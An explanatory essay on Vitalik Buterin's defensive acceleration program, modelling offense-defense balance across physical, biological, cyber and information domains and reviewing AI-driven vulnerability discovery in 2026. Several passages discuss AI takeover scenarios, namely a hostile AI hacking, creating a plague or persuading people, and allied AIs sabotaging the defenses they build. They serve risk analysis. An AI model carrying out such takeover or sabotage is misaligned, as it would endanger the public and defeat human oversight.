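# Defensive acceleration: can physical, biological, cyber and information defenses all be strengthened at once?

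## What does defensive acceleration ask for?

Defensive acceleration, usually shortened to d/acc, is a program for speeding up inventions that protect people more than they help attackers. Its supporters also favor inventions that spread power rather than concentrate it. The program covers physical defense, biological defense, cyber defense (the security of computers and software) and information defense (protection against deception). Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, named the program in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) and developed it in a sequel, *d/acc* (January 2025).

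Buterin's first essay, which ran to 10,000 words (Fortune, 2023), replied to a "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Andreessen called for faster technology and put his trust in markets to deliver it. Buterin agrees with much of this, and points to a century of life expectancy figures in which the overall rise dwarfs the dips from both world wars and the Spanish flu. He disagrees with Andreessen about how the direction of technology should be set. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate moved engineers, companies and public funders to work on them. He argues that the profit motive alone would not have led to those directions. The examples show that people can steer technology, but they all concern damage that built up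 slowly enough for a repair to catch up, and an engineered plague might not allow that much time.

### Four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides atoms by size, into large-scale physical defense and small-scale defense against disease. He divides bits into cyber and information defense, using a criterion other than size.

At the large scale, Buterin considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated technology. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that has helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. He thinks broken supply chains would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, more than blast and radiation. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he asked for a "Starlink of electricity", meaning solar power that lets a village run without the grid. He is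 much warier of weapons, because people who go into military technology to help one country in one war have no say over who uses the result in the next. He has this concern despite Ukraine's apparent defensive success in cheaply destroying about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with almost no navy of its own. The physical part of his program therefore favors surviving attacks more than shooting them down.

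For disease, the simplest of his technologies is clean indoor air. He told 80,000 Hours that filters or ultraviolet lamps could clear a typical virus particle from a room in about a minute, where today it might linger for an hour. He gave the example of a pathogen that kills 45% of the people it infects and has a reproduction number (R0) of 18, meaning that one infected person infects 18 others when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once the effective number drops below 1. Cleaner air might cut the 18 to nine or lower. Nine would still be catastrophic, so he adds wastewater testing for early warning, nasal sprays, and vaccines that local equipment can produce within days. The sequel has a scene set in 2042 in which the effective number falls below 1 through filtered air combined with 60% of people masking when a pocket air tester beeps and staying home when they test positive. He chose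 these figures as illustrations, not estimates, but in his examples no single measure is enough by itself.

His favorite cyber example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To guard against floods of fake traffic, website operators often give puzzles to visitors who use privacy software or connect from countries the operators distrust. A visitor could instead use the digital signature in her passport to make a zero-knowledge proof that she is a real citizen of some country, without revealing which citizen. The proof can also generate an identifier that is the same every time she runs it but can't be traced back to her, so an attacker cannot pose as a million people and nobody has to keep a list of names.

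For information defense he points to Community Notes, the feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. Its software fits a statistical model to all the votes users have cast on notes, estimates how much of each note's approval comes from shared politics, and displays the notes that still score well without it. A note that appeals to only one political camp therefore tends to stay hidden, even if it gets many votes.

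Cyber defense and information defense differ in whether people can agree on who the attacker is. In cyber defense, Buterin told Wiblin, "any reasonable human being would agree who the attacker is": if someone drains your wallet, the thief is the attacker. People agree less about scams and misinformation. Some Bitcoin enthusiasts, he observed, call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer, and people have confidently labeled things misinformation that later turned out to be true. As a result, engineers can often prove mathematically that a piece of cryptography does what it should, while a defense against deception has to draw on the judgment of many people, and its designers must avoid appointing anyone as the judge of truth. Some tools fall between the two domains, such as software that warns a user before she signs a fraudulent transaction, as Buterin says in *My techno-optimism*. He also admits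 that he can fairly be accused of "shoehorning" when he files tools for reaching consensus under defense at all.

### The offense-defense balance

Buterin sums up the program's aim as moving the balance between offense and defense toward defense, but he describes that balance only in words. The simplest way to make it exact is to divide the cost of a successful attack by the cost of preventing it. If the ratio is above 1, defense is cheaper and the domain is defense-dominant, and below 1 it is offense-dominant.

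Suppose that breaking into a clinic's patient records costs a criminal group \$50,000, and keeping the group out costs the clinic \$200,000. The balance is 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25, which favors the attackers. If a new tool for finding security holes cuts the clinic's cost to \$40,000, the balance rises to 1.25. But the criminals can use the tool too. If it cuts their cost to \$10,000, the balance returns to 0.25 and the attackers regain their advantage. This is why the program focuses on technologies that favor defenders, not just ones defenders can use.

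The balance also depends on what counts as a single defense. Take the better case, with a balance of 1.25, and suppose there are a hundred such clinics and the criminals do not care which one they rob. Protecting all of them costs \$4 million, while one successful break-in costs the criminals \$50,000, so the balance for the whole group is 0.0125. A domain can therefore favor defense at each site but favor attackers across a country. The ratio also leaves out how much harm a successful attack does, which matters a great deal when the attack is a pandemic rather than a theft.

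Sorting real technologies by this measure takes judgment. Buterin calls nuclear weapons offense-favoring and nuclear power roughly neutral, and he accepts that the same technology can play different roles over different periods. He compares the concept to freedom, a word that stays useful even though people argue about its edge cases. That is a fair defense of the concept, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to fund a tool that finds software flaws, because that tool is an edge case.

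He also grants that defensive acceleration may not work in some domains. He writes that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor, and he limits his claim to areas where technology can shift the balance toward the defender.

### Where the idea comes from

The core idea of d/acc is older than the name. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, call it differential technology development, which means choosing the order in which technologies arrive so that the protective ones come first. Buterin credits them and recommends a 2022 exposition by Oxford researchers. He says that to an effective altruist, d/acc is a "re-branding" of their idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

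Order matters when one invention makes another safe. If everybody will eventually have both cheap gene synthesis and fast vaccines, getting the vaccines ten years earlier makes that decade much less dangerous, even though the world ends up with the same technology. According to Wiblin, nearly everyone in the debate between AI enthusiasts and AI worriers wants the useful technologies eventually, but they disagree about whether the order matters.

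Speeding up protective technology or slowing down dangerous technology can change which arrives first, and Buterin's first essay focuses on speeding up protection. Critics concerned with AI safety told him that this would be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three to five years away. He calls this the most compelling argument against the essay, and in the sequel he responds by proposing legal liability and a way to pause the world's large-scale computing hardware, both meant to slow things down.

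### Mountains and steppes

Buterin wants strong defenses for a political reason as well as for safety, and the political reason explains most of what d/acc adds to differential technology development.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the point of defensive acceleration is to make the world look more like mountains and rivers and less like the steppes. One of his examples is Switzerland, which hands much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He likes to point out that many Swiss do not know who their president is. The country's mountains have helped protect it, including for about four years of the Second World War when Nazi power surrounded it. He contrasts it with the Mongolian steppes, where nothing stops an army on horseback and people can only be conquerors or conquered. He also cites Zomia, the highland region of Southeast Asia where the anthropologist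 James C. Scott described peoples who lived outside any state, and he borrows a similar contrast between sea powers and land powers from the historian Sarah Paine. A community that refuses to submit can survive where defense is easy, but where defense is hard, Buterin expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

These few well-chosen cases do not establish a general rule. Buterin gives part of the credit for Switzerland to good political strategy. In his sequel, he writes that he wants defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles strongly favored defenders, yet a lord who owned one could coerce people who did not. Whether strong defense produces freedom therefore depends partly on who controls it.

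Buterin says the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential, all at once. In *d/acc*, he explains why by asking what happens to someone who gives up one of them.

Without defense, defensive acceleration becomes a decentralized version of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Many people would hold power, but each could do great damage. Buterin thinks such a world would face a constant risk of catastrophe, and that sooner or later someone would offer protection and keep power permanently.

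Vitalik Buterin argues that without decentralization, protection falls to a central authority, which can itself be the danger. His example is Covid. He writes that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic (its origin remains disputed), that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and that mandates provoked a backlash that may last for decades. He made a similar complaint in his first essay, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without detailing its reasons. Too many plans for saving the world, he wrote, give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope for the best. Nine small online polls that he ran point the same way. In each, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting a single body monopolize it. His followers are not a random sample of the public, but the result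 held on all three platforms and for all three candidate monopolists.

Without acceleration, the program would become an attempt to hold technology still. Buterin objects that people die when technology is delayed, and that restraint is unstable unless someone enforces it everywhere, because anyone who secretly cheats gains an advantage. He concedes that restraint sometimes works for a while, and counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

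He acknowledges that founders who decentralize a project, leaving no central point of control, lose many of the usual ways of making money. Most leading projects in the fields he cares about, including vaccines, are proprietary, and he discusses ways to fund open alternatives at length in the sequel.

Buterin's case for working on all four domains together is most concrete when he discusses AI. He says a hostile AI could take over by hacking our computers, creating a plague, or persuading us to trust it or to distrust one another. He matches these routes with cyber, biological and information defense, in that order, but leaves out physical defense. An obvious worry is that an attacker needs only one open route. Buterin replies that strength in some domains can compensate for weakness in another, though others dispute this.

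### Who has taken it up

The essay pleased people who agreed on little else. Wiblin guessed that it was the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known account devoted to jokes about AI killing everyone had ever shared approvingly. Two days after the essay came out, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen wrote up his reactions in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He described a stance that combines ideas people usually treat as opposed and can't be reduced to "stop" or "go faster".

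In 2024 the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program for defensive companies called "def/acc". It paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest \$250,000. Entrepreneur First's co-founder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. That November the Ethereum conference Devcon (2024) devoted a full day to d/acc, with themes that went beyond the four domains to include brain technology, longevity and decentralized AI.

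By 2026 the phrase had reached the largest AI companies. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) used "defensive acceleration" in the heading of a section on strategy. The company was widening access to its cyber tools to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and it offered the most capable version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted customers in the highest tiers. This is defensive acceleration in only one of the four domains, and it depends on identity checks run by a single company. OpenAI writes that it does not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and "Democratizing cyber defense" is the first pillar of a separate OpenAI action plan. But Buterin's sequel lists identity checks on customers among the harmful side effects that good liability rules should avoid. OpenAI uses "democratic" to mean that many people can qualify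 for access, while Buterin uses it to mean that nobody is in a position to refuse them.

OpenAI's version is arguably the more responsible one for a tool that attackers would also want, but it is very different from the natural defense that mountains provide.

Buterin expected this sort of drift. He told 80,000 Hours that when he publishes a post within Ethereum saying that something would be good to do, people redescribe what they were already doing as a contribution to his vision. His impression was that the result is "10% change of behaviour, but 90% re-narrativising". He sympathized with cautious critics who feared that AI accelerationists would declare their own products to be the defensive kind, and he also thought it fair to worry that people would use the idea as an excuse to block whatever anyone was building. He answered that every ideology has this problem, and that a good slogan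 needs teeth and has to be in the hands of people, whom he did not identify, who care more about the goal than about making their existing business look compatible with it.

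## Does one undefended domain undo the defense of the others?

Wei Dai, a cryptologist and computer scientist, responded to Buterin's first essay with a reason to think one undefended domain could undo the defense of the others. He expects AI to become a much better scientist than people are, and so to speed up many lines of research at once. An advantage for attackers in any one of them could be enough to cause human extinction or destabilize the world, and he thinks people would have to be very lucky for every line to favor defenders. Rob Wiblin put this argument to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview.

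Dai doesn't need to know which technology will favor offense. Suppose AI opens up 20 lines of research, and each has an independent 5% chance of favoring offense. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. These numbers are made up, but the chance rises quickly with the number of lines. The lines also don't have to fall inside Buterin's four domains. In the interview, Buterin wondered how anyone would start defending against an attacker who went beyond disease to some form of nanotechnology.

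Wiblin suggested that biology might be harder to defend than the other domains. Engineers can patch a program almost as soon as they find a flaw, but nobody can patch the human body, which has to rely on indirect help such as vaccines. He acknowledged that air purifiers weaken this argument, since they work against many germs without changing anyone's body.

Buterin replied that one offense-dominant domain "isn't a failure condition", because defense-dominant domains can compensate for it, and he said this had happened many times. For example, cannons gave attackers a strong advantage against castles, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors offense more now than it did a thousand years ago.

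The example is weaker than it looks because Buterin classes nuclear weapons as offense-favoring, and once they count as physical warfare it is hard to call the comparison unclear. He also averages over many battles, which makes sense for losses that a civilization can survive, but not for extinction. And he doesn't explain how the compensation works, since secure software does not stop a virus from spreading through a train carriage. Whether he is right depends on how the domains are connected.

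### Chains and walls

Economists faced a similar problem in studying public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. They usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this summation rule with two others. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, which is roughly what happens when laboratories race to find a vaccine and a single success is enough.

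Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems and explains them with the defenses of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on the combined work of all the builders, the rule is the sum of their efforts. If the city's safety depends on the lowest point of the wall, the rule is weakest-link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best-shot.

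Dai's worry fits the uneven wall. Buterin's reply needs the domains to work like several walls, or at least like a sum.

The rule also affects how hard people try. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. This is probably because nobody responsible for a link can rely on a neighbor to make up for its weakness. He thought the weakest-link result helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

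Varian's results are less encouraging when some people care much more than others. He doesn't specify how effort turns into reliability, but a convenient choice is $1 - e^{-x}$, where $x$ is effort, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. A person who gains $v$ from a working system and pays $c$ per unit of effort would then want a reliability of $1 - c/v$. Suppose three people gain 100 times what a unit of effort costs them, and a fourth gains only five times the cost. The three want 99% reliability and the fourth wants 80%. Under summation, the three supply 99% between them and the fourth does nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the system reaches at most 80%, and the other three stop there too, because any effort beyond the fourth person's is wasted.

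It can also end up below 80%. If everyone expects the others to do nothing, nobody gains by being the only one to work, so zero effort is stable as well. Varian shows that this doesn't happen when people act in turn and can see what the others did, because the group then settles on the best of the stable outcomes. But a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds effort very burdensome, so systems that follow the weakest-link rule become less reliable as they grow.

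Varian's analysis also bears on the legal liability that Buterin proposes in *d/acc*. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure compensates the others, and people who expect full compensation have no reason to take care themselves. That does little harm when one person can do all the work, but a lot when any one person's lapse can cause a failure for everyone. Varian concludes that courts should use a negligence rule in the second case, so that people pay only if they fell short of a set standard of care. Because the standard is known, people also know how much effort to expect from others.

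Varian's model with an attacker gives Buterin a better argument than his cannons do. In the model, the system's chance of surviving depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side weighs its cost per unit of effort against what it has at stake. Suppose a unit of defense costs \$4 and the defender would lose \$1,000 if the system failed, while a unit of attack costs \$1 and the attacker would gain \$50. The defender's ratio of cost to stake is 0.004 and the attacker's is 0.02. Because the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, even though a unit of attack costs a quarter as much as a unit of defense. An offense-dominant domain can therefore stay safe if its defenders have enough at stake and can afford the defense. If the attacker would gain \$500, his ratio drops to 0.002, and the defender has to make the maximum effort while the attacker keeps attacking. The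 model therefore offers little reassurance against someone who wants a catastrophe for its own sake.

### Routes and steps

The weakest-link rule can't be literally true for separate dangers, because it would mean that clean air is worthless as long as software is insecure. A city that stops an outbreak saves lives regardless of what hackers do that year.

Probabilities handle this better. Let $p_i$ be the chance in a given year that an attack through domain $i$ causes a catastrophe. Suppose the domains are alternative routes, so that an attack through any of them is enough, and suppose the attacks are independent of one another. The world gets through the year only if all the domains hold, so the risk is

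$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

In this illustrative example, each of the four domains starts with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and defenders can reduce a domain's risk to 0.1%.

| Domains | Risk in one year | Risk over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four at 2% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Three at 0.1%, one at 2% | 2.3% | 50% |
| All four at 0.1% | 0.4% | 11% |

One undefended domain does not undo the defense of the others, since hardening three domains still removes about 70% of the yearly risk. But even perfect defense of those three would leave a 2% risk each year, which adds up to about 45% over 30 years. Further spending should go to the fourth domain, because bringing it down to the current level of the others would remove 1.9 percentage points of yearly risk, while perfecting the other three could remove at most 0.3.

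The picture is much worse if the open domain is very dangerous. Give it a 50% chance of catastrophe each year instead of 2%. Hardening the other three then lowers the total only from 53% to 50%. Dai's argument is about a domain of this kind, and against one of those, strength elsewhere is nearly irrelevant. So the claim that one offense-dominant domain ruins everything is true or false depending on how bad that domain is, which the label "offense-dominant" doesn't tell us. (The formula also assumes that attackers stick to their methods. If the ones who would have used a hardened domain move to the open one, its 2% will rise.)

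The number of possible attackers matters in the same way as the number of domains. If 100 groups each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 9.5% per year. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad* bases its case against defensive acceleration on this problem. It considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. The post argues that if every country, company and individual can train an ASI, and an ASI can develop cheap weapons that threaten everyone, then each of these actors endangers all of civilization. It accepts that some domains, such as cryptography, have effective defenses available to everyone, but denies that all future domains will. It concludes that the only solution is to take power away from these actors before they can build such weapons.

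That is very close to the central authority Buterin wants to avoid. But the conclusion holds only if defenders can do little about the cheap weapon. If they can cut each group's chance from 0.1% to 0.001%, the combined chance for 100 groups falls from 9.5% to 0.1%, and nobody has to be disempowered.

Everything changes when an attack needs several steps to succeed. Let $q_i$ be the chance that the attacker gets past step $i$, given that he has passed the earlier ones. His chance of getting past all of them is

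$$\prod_i q_i.$$

An attacker who must complete three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 12.5% of the time. If defenders cut his chance at one step to 5%, he succeeds 1.25% of the time. To get the same result by improving all three steps equally, they would have to cut each to about 23%. One well-defended step also caps the overall risk, because the attacker would succeed only 5% of the time even if he were certain to complete the other two.

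Compensation is large here, so the dispute between Dai and Buterin comes down to whether an attacker can choose one domain or has to get through several.

### Hacking, plague and persuasion

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over: hacking, plague and persuasion. He told Wiblin that fixing cybersecurity would "kneecap" the whole class of scenarios in which a superintelligence hacks things. If the three are alternative routes, he is right and the fix would be useful, but plague and persuasion would remain as dangerous as before.

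The domains look more like steps when we consider how an AI would create a plague. It would need a laboratory, which it might get by hacking into automated equipment or persuading a person to do the work. The disease would then have to spread despite any biological defenses. Suppose that hacking and persuasion each work half the time, that the AI can try both, and that the disease gets past the biological defenses half the time. The AI would get a laboratory 75% of the time and succeed overall 37.5% of the time.

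If defenders cut the chance of successful hacking to 5%, the attack's total chance of success falls only to 26%, because the AI can still persuade someone. If they also cut the chance of successful persuasion to 5%, the total falls to 4.9%. If they instead cut only the disease's chance of spreading to 5%, the total falls to 3.8%. Strong biological defense alone lowers the total slightly more than strong cyber and information defense together because every version of this attack needs the disease to spread.

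If the attacker is a small group of people with a laboratory they know how to use, instead of an AI, they don't need to hack or persuade anybody. Cyber and information defense do nothing to stop them, and their chance of success is the full 50%. A strong domain can therefore compensate for weak biological defense against one attacker but not against another.

Physical defense, the domain missing from Buterin's list, can compensate in a different way. Resilient infrastructure mostly reduces the damage from an attack that has already succeeded. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that hackers shut down a country's electricity for months, and that a million people would die as a result. If villages and hospitals with their own solar power cut the deaths to 100,000, the expected loss falls from 20,000 lives a year to 2,000, the same reduction as making the hack ten times less likely. Resilient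 infrastructure works against any attack that kills through broken supply chains, but it would do little against persuasion, because backup power doesn't stop people from being talked into handing over control.

Weak information defense can also weaken the other domains. An employee who falls for a convincing message can give away a password that no software flaw would have exposed. The people in Buterin's 2042 scene will put on their masks only if they believe their air testers. In the formula for steps, a successful deception raises the other $q_i$. Information defense therefore matters more than its place as one of four domains suggests, at least if persuasive AI turns out to be hard to resist.

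otto.barten and Martin (2025), the first of them writing under a forum username, come close to both sides of the argument in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They warn that if a hostile AI wins in any single domain "sufficient for takeover", it can break the entire defensive framework. They also see a basic unfairness in the contest, since defensive AI has to obey the law and hostile AI does not. Yet they still judge a "Swiss cheese" strategy the most promising, meaning many layers of defense whose holes are in different places. These views fit together if few domains are sufficient by themselves. Their word "sufficient" carries most of the weight, and a plague with a high death rate seems the likeliest of Buterin's three to meet it.

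### Many layers around one target

The best case for layered defense comes from the cyber domain, where defenders can often force an attacker through several defenses. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) asked how well those layers would hold if AI made attacks much more numerous and inventive. Today's large-scale attacks often use self-spreading programs or networks of hijacked computers that repeat the same method, so the attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. AI agents might make every attempt different.

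In the simplest version of Lohn's model, an attacker has to get past $n$ defenses, each of which fails with probability $p$. One attempt succeeds with probability $p^n$, and the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

Ten weak defenses that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, 25 of them would keep it below 0.1% against a million attempts. An attacker would need more than 300,000 times as many attempts to cancel out the 15 extra defenses, because each new defense multiplies the attacker's difficulty, while each new attempt adds only a little to the chance of success.

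Lohn also considers defenses that are only meant to slow the attacker down until he is detected. If defenders detect intruders at rate $\lambda$ and each defense takes time $\tau$ to overcome, the chance of getting through all $n$ undetected is $e^{-\lambda\tau n}$. For a given number of defenses, this chance depends only on the product $\lambda\tau$, which compares the speed of detection with the speed of attack. When the product is 1, about 20 defenses are enough to hold off a million attacks at the same 0.1% risk. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the product stays the same, though faster attackers can also try more often. If AI speeds up only the attackers and the product drops to a half, defenders need about 40. Lohn does not claim to know whether AI will raise or lower the product. Defenders can deliberately slow attacks down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions,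 and attackers often choose to go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

These results assume that an attacker who fails learns nothing. Suppose instead that each defense stops the attacker once, and that he then knows how to beat it every time. He needs only $2n$ attempts to get through $n$ defenses, or 40 attempts for 20 defenses, so layering loses its huge advantage.

Detection brings much of it back. In Lohn's combined model, an attacker keeps trying a defense until it breaks, and it stays broken, so he needs about $n(1-p)/p$ failed attempts to get through them all. If he goes unnoticed with probability $u$ on each attempt, the chance that he is never noticed is

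$$u^{\,n(1-p)/p}.$$

Lohn assumes that defenders who catch an intruder can see from their records which defenses the intruder broke, and can repair them. In his example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through is under 5%. Doubling the number of defenses, the attempts each one takes to break, or the detection rate lowers this chance to about one in 100 million. Doubling the number of attackers raises it only to about 9%.

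If nobody is watching, $u$ is 1 and the attackers always get through eventually. Defense in the model therefore depends heavily on detection and repair, which are much easier for a company with good logs than for a small clinic. Lohn points out that adding defenses may also be difficult, because each one can slow down or annoy the people who work behind it.

The model describes one target. If an attacker must get past every layer at an organization but needs to breach only one of 1,000 organizations, and each has a 0.1% chance of being breached, the attacker has a 63% chance of success. Adding eight more layers at every organization, each of which the attacker has a 43% chance of passing, would bring that back to about 0.1%. Layers can therefore protect a large number of targets, but only if nearly every target has them.

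Lohn's result doesn't show that strong cyber defense makes up for weak biological defense. The multiplication works because the attacker has to pass every layer, and a pathogen doesn't have to pass a firewall. Applying the result to disease would require layers that the pathogen does have to pass, such as filtered air and vaccines.

### Defenses that fail together

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the defenses fail for separate reasons. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of three steps has a 12.5% chance of getting through all three only if beating one doesn't help with the next. If one stolen administrator password opens all three, his chance is 50%.

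AI could create this problem across domains. In the AI 2027 scenario, the most capable AI systems ally with one another and take over. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argues that people in such a world would have much better defenses, but a commenter replied that the same allied AIs would be making those defenses. The AIs could leave out any defense that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of AI companies instead of a few might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

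This objection is stronger than the point about separate domains, because it applies even when an attack has to get through all of them. Cyber, biological and information defense could all look strong and all fail on the same day. But the objection applies only to defenses that depend on AI. An air filter built in 2025 doesn't depend on an AI's loyalty, and people can test it. Mathematical proofs have some of the same advantage, because a simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it.

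Buterin's reply to Dai was more cautious than the line about failure conditions suggests. He finds it plausible that technology will eventually level off somewhere reasonably good for defenders, but he agreed with Wiblin that getting there could be rocky. In the table, if defenders harden three domains today and the fourth in ten years, the risk over that decade is about 21%, compared with 4% if they harden all four today, even though the end point is the same. Buterin told Wiblin that he was open to slowing down specific sectors if it became clear over the next decade that defensive technology was not enough.

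## How well can computers and software be defended?

Beyond adding layers of defense, Buterin has a more ambitious hope of removing the mistakes that attackers rely on. Many attacks use a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its programmers never intended. If everyone, including attackers, had a perfect tool for finding these flaws, developers could run it on a new program and fix every flaw before release. Attackers who ran the same tool on the released program would then find nothing to exploit.

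The developer does better than the clinic in the earlier example because she can use the tool before criminals do. The argument is therefore stronger for new code than for old code. Most programs in use today were released before any such tool existed, so their developers and attackers start searching for flaws at the same time.

### When the flaws run out

No real tool is perfect, so it matters who benefits as imperfect tools improve. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, but helps the defender once both are investing a lot, according to a summary in Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). When each side knows only a few flaws, they are unlikely to know the same ones, so the attacker can use flaws the defender has missed. But a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests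 enough could find them all.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw independently with probability $f$, and the defender fixes every flaw she finds. The attacker then has $100f(1-f)$ usable flaws on average, and the chance that he has at least one is $1-(1-f(1-f))^{100}$.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance he has at least one |
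| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

If an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of a program's flaws, the number known only to the attacker grows until that share reaches half, and then shrinks. Better flaw-finding therefore starts to help the defender only after that point. The attacker is exactly as likely to have a way in when both sides find 99% of the flaws as when both find 1%.

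Real programs are harder to clean up than this one because developers keep adding code, and Murphy and Stone note that even security fixes can introduce new flaws. However, the example is too pessimistic if both sides use the same AI model. They will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who runs it first leaves the attacker fewer to exploit than the table suggests. She then has to worry mainly about an attacker with a newer model.

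The history of the Firefox browser in 2026 suggests that this worry is serious. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated high-severity. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in a single release while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, OpenAI researchers used a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find another 81, all high-severity and previously unknown (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). These counts mix severities, and some of the flaws may be in recent code, so we can't tell from them whether Firefox is running out of flaws. But an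 attacker who had GPT-6 Cyber while Mozilla had only Claude Mythos Preview would have found many flaws to exploit.

OpenAI made a more direct comparison on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. With the same testing system, GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) for 166 vulnerabilities and GPT-6 Cyber for 948, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A defender who had fixed everything the older model could exploit would have left at least 782 vulnerabilities that the newer one could. The kernel is among the most closely studied programs in the world, yet it still seems far from the bottom rows of the table.

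### From flaw to fix

Finding a flaw in a program protects nobody until a fix reaches the computers that run it. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it privately to the program's maintainers, write a patch (corrected code), and get users to install it.

AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities more than any other part of securing software. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give about 50 organizations that maintain important software early use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that these organizations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month or so. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Much of the world's software depends on open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse but which volunteers often maintain.

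Verifying flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic sends candidate flaws to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainers. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates by November 2 and confirmed about 94% of those reviewed. AI can also help with verification, as in the Linux test, where OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 of 2,308 suspected flaws by themselves.

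Someone who finds a software flaw usually keeps it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. AI undermines this arrangement by making it easier for others to find the same flaw in the meantime. *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes security researcher Himanshu Anand, who declared the 90-day policy dead. He described ten unrelated researchers finding the same bug within six weeks, and AI turning a published patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. This is one researcher's account, but something similar happened with PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 describes critical PHP flaws that the security company Wiz discovered independently of OpenAI's partners. A coalition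 took two months to fix them safely.

The backlog builds up at the patch-writing stage. AI can draft a patch, but a maintainer has to decide whether it is right and whether it breaks anything else. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded Anthropic's counts in May, and the dashboard itself gives the later ones.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
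| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, even though the share with a patch has doubled. Over the same period, Anthropic sent maintainers 6.6 reports for every patch they released.

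In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still inside the 90-day window, Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had made quietly, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer holds for the May reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have been open in November, more than five months later. Anthropic may still be missing fixes, and maintainers may sensibly leave trivial flaws alone, but overload now looks like the main explanation.

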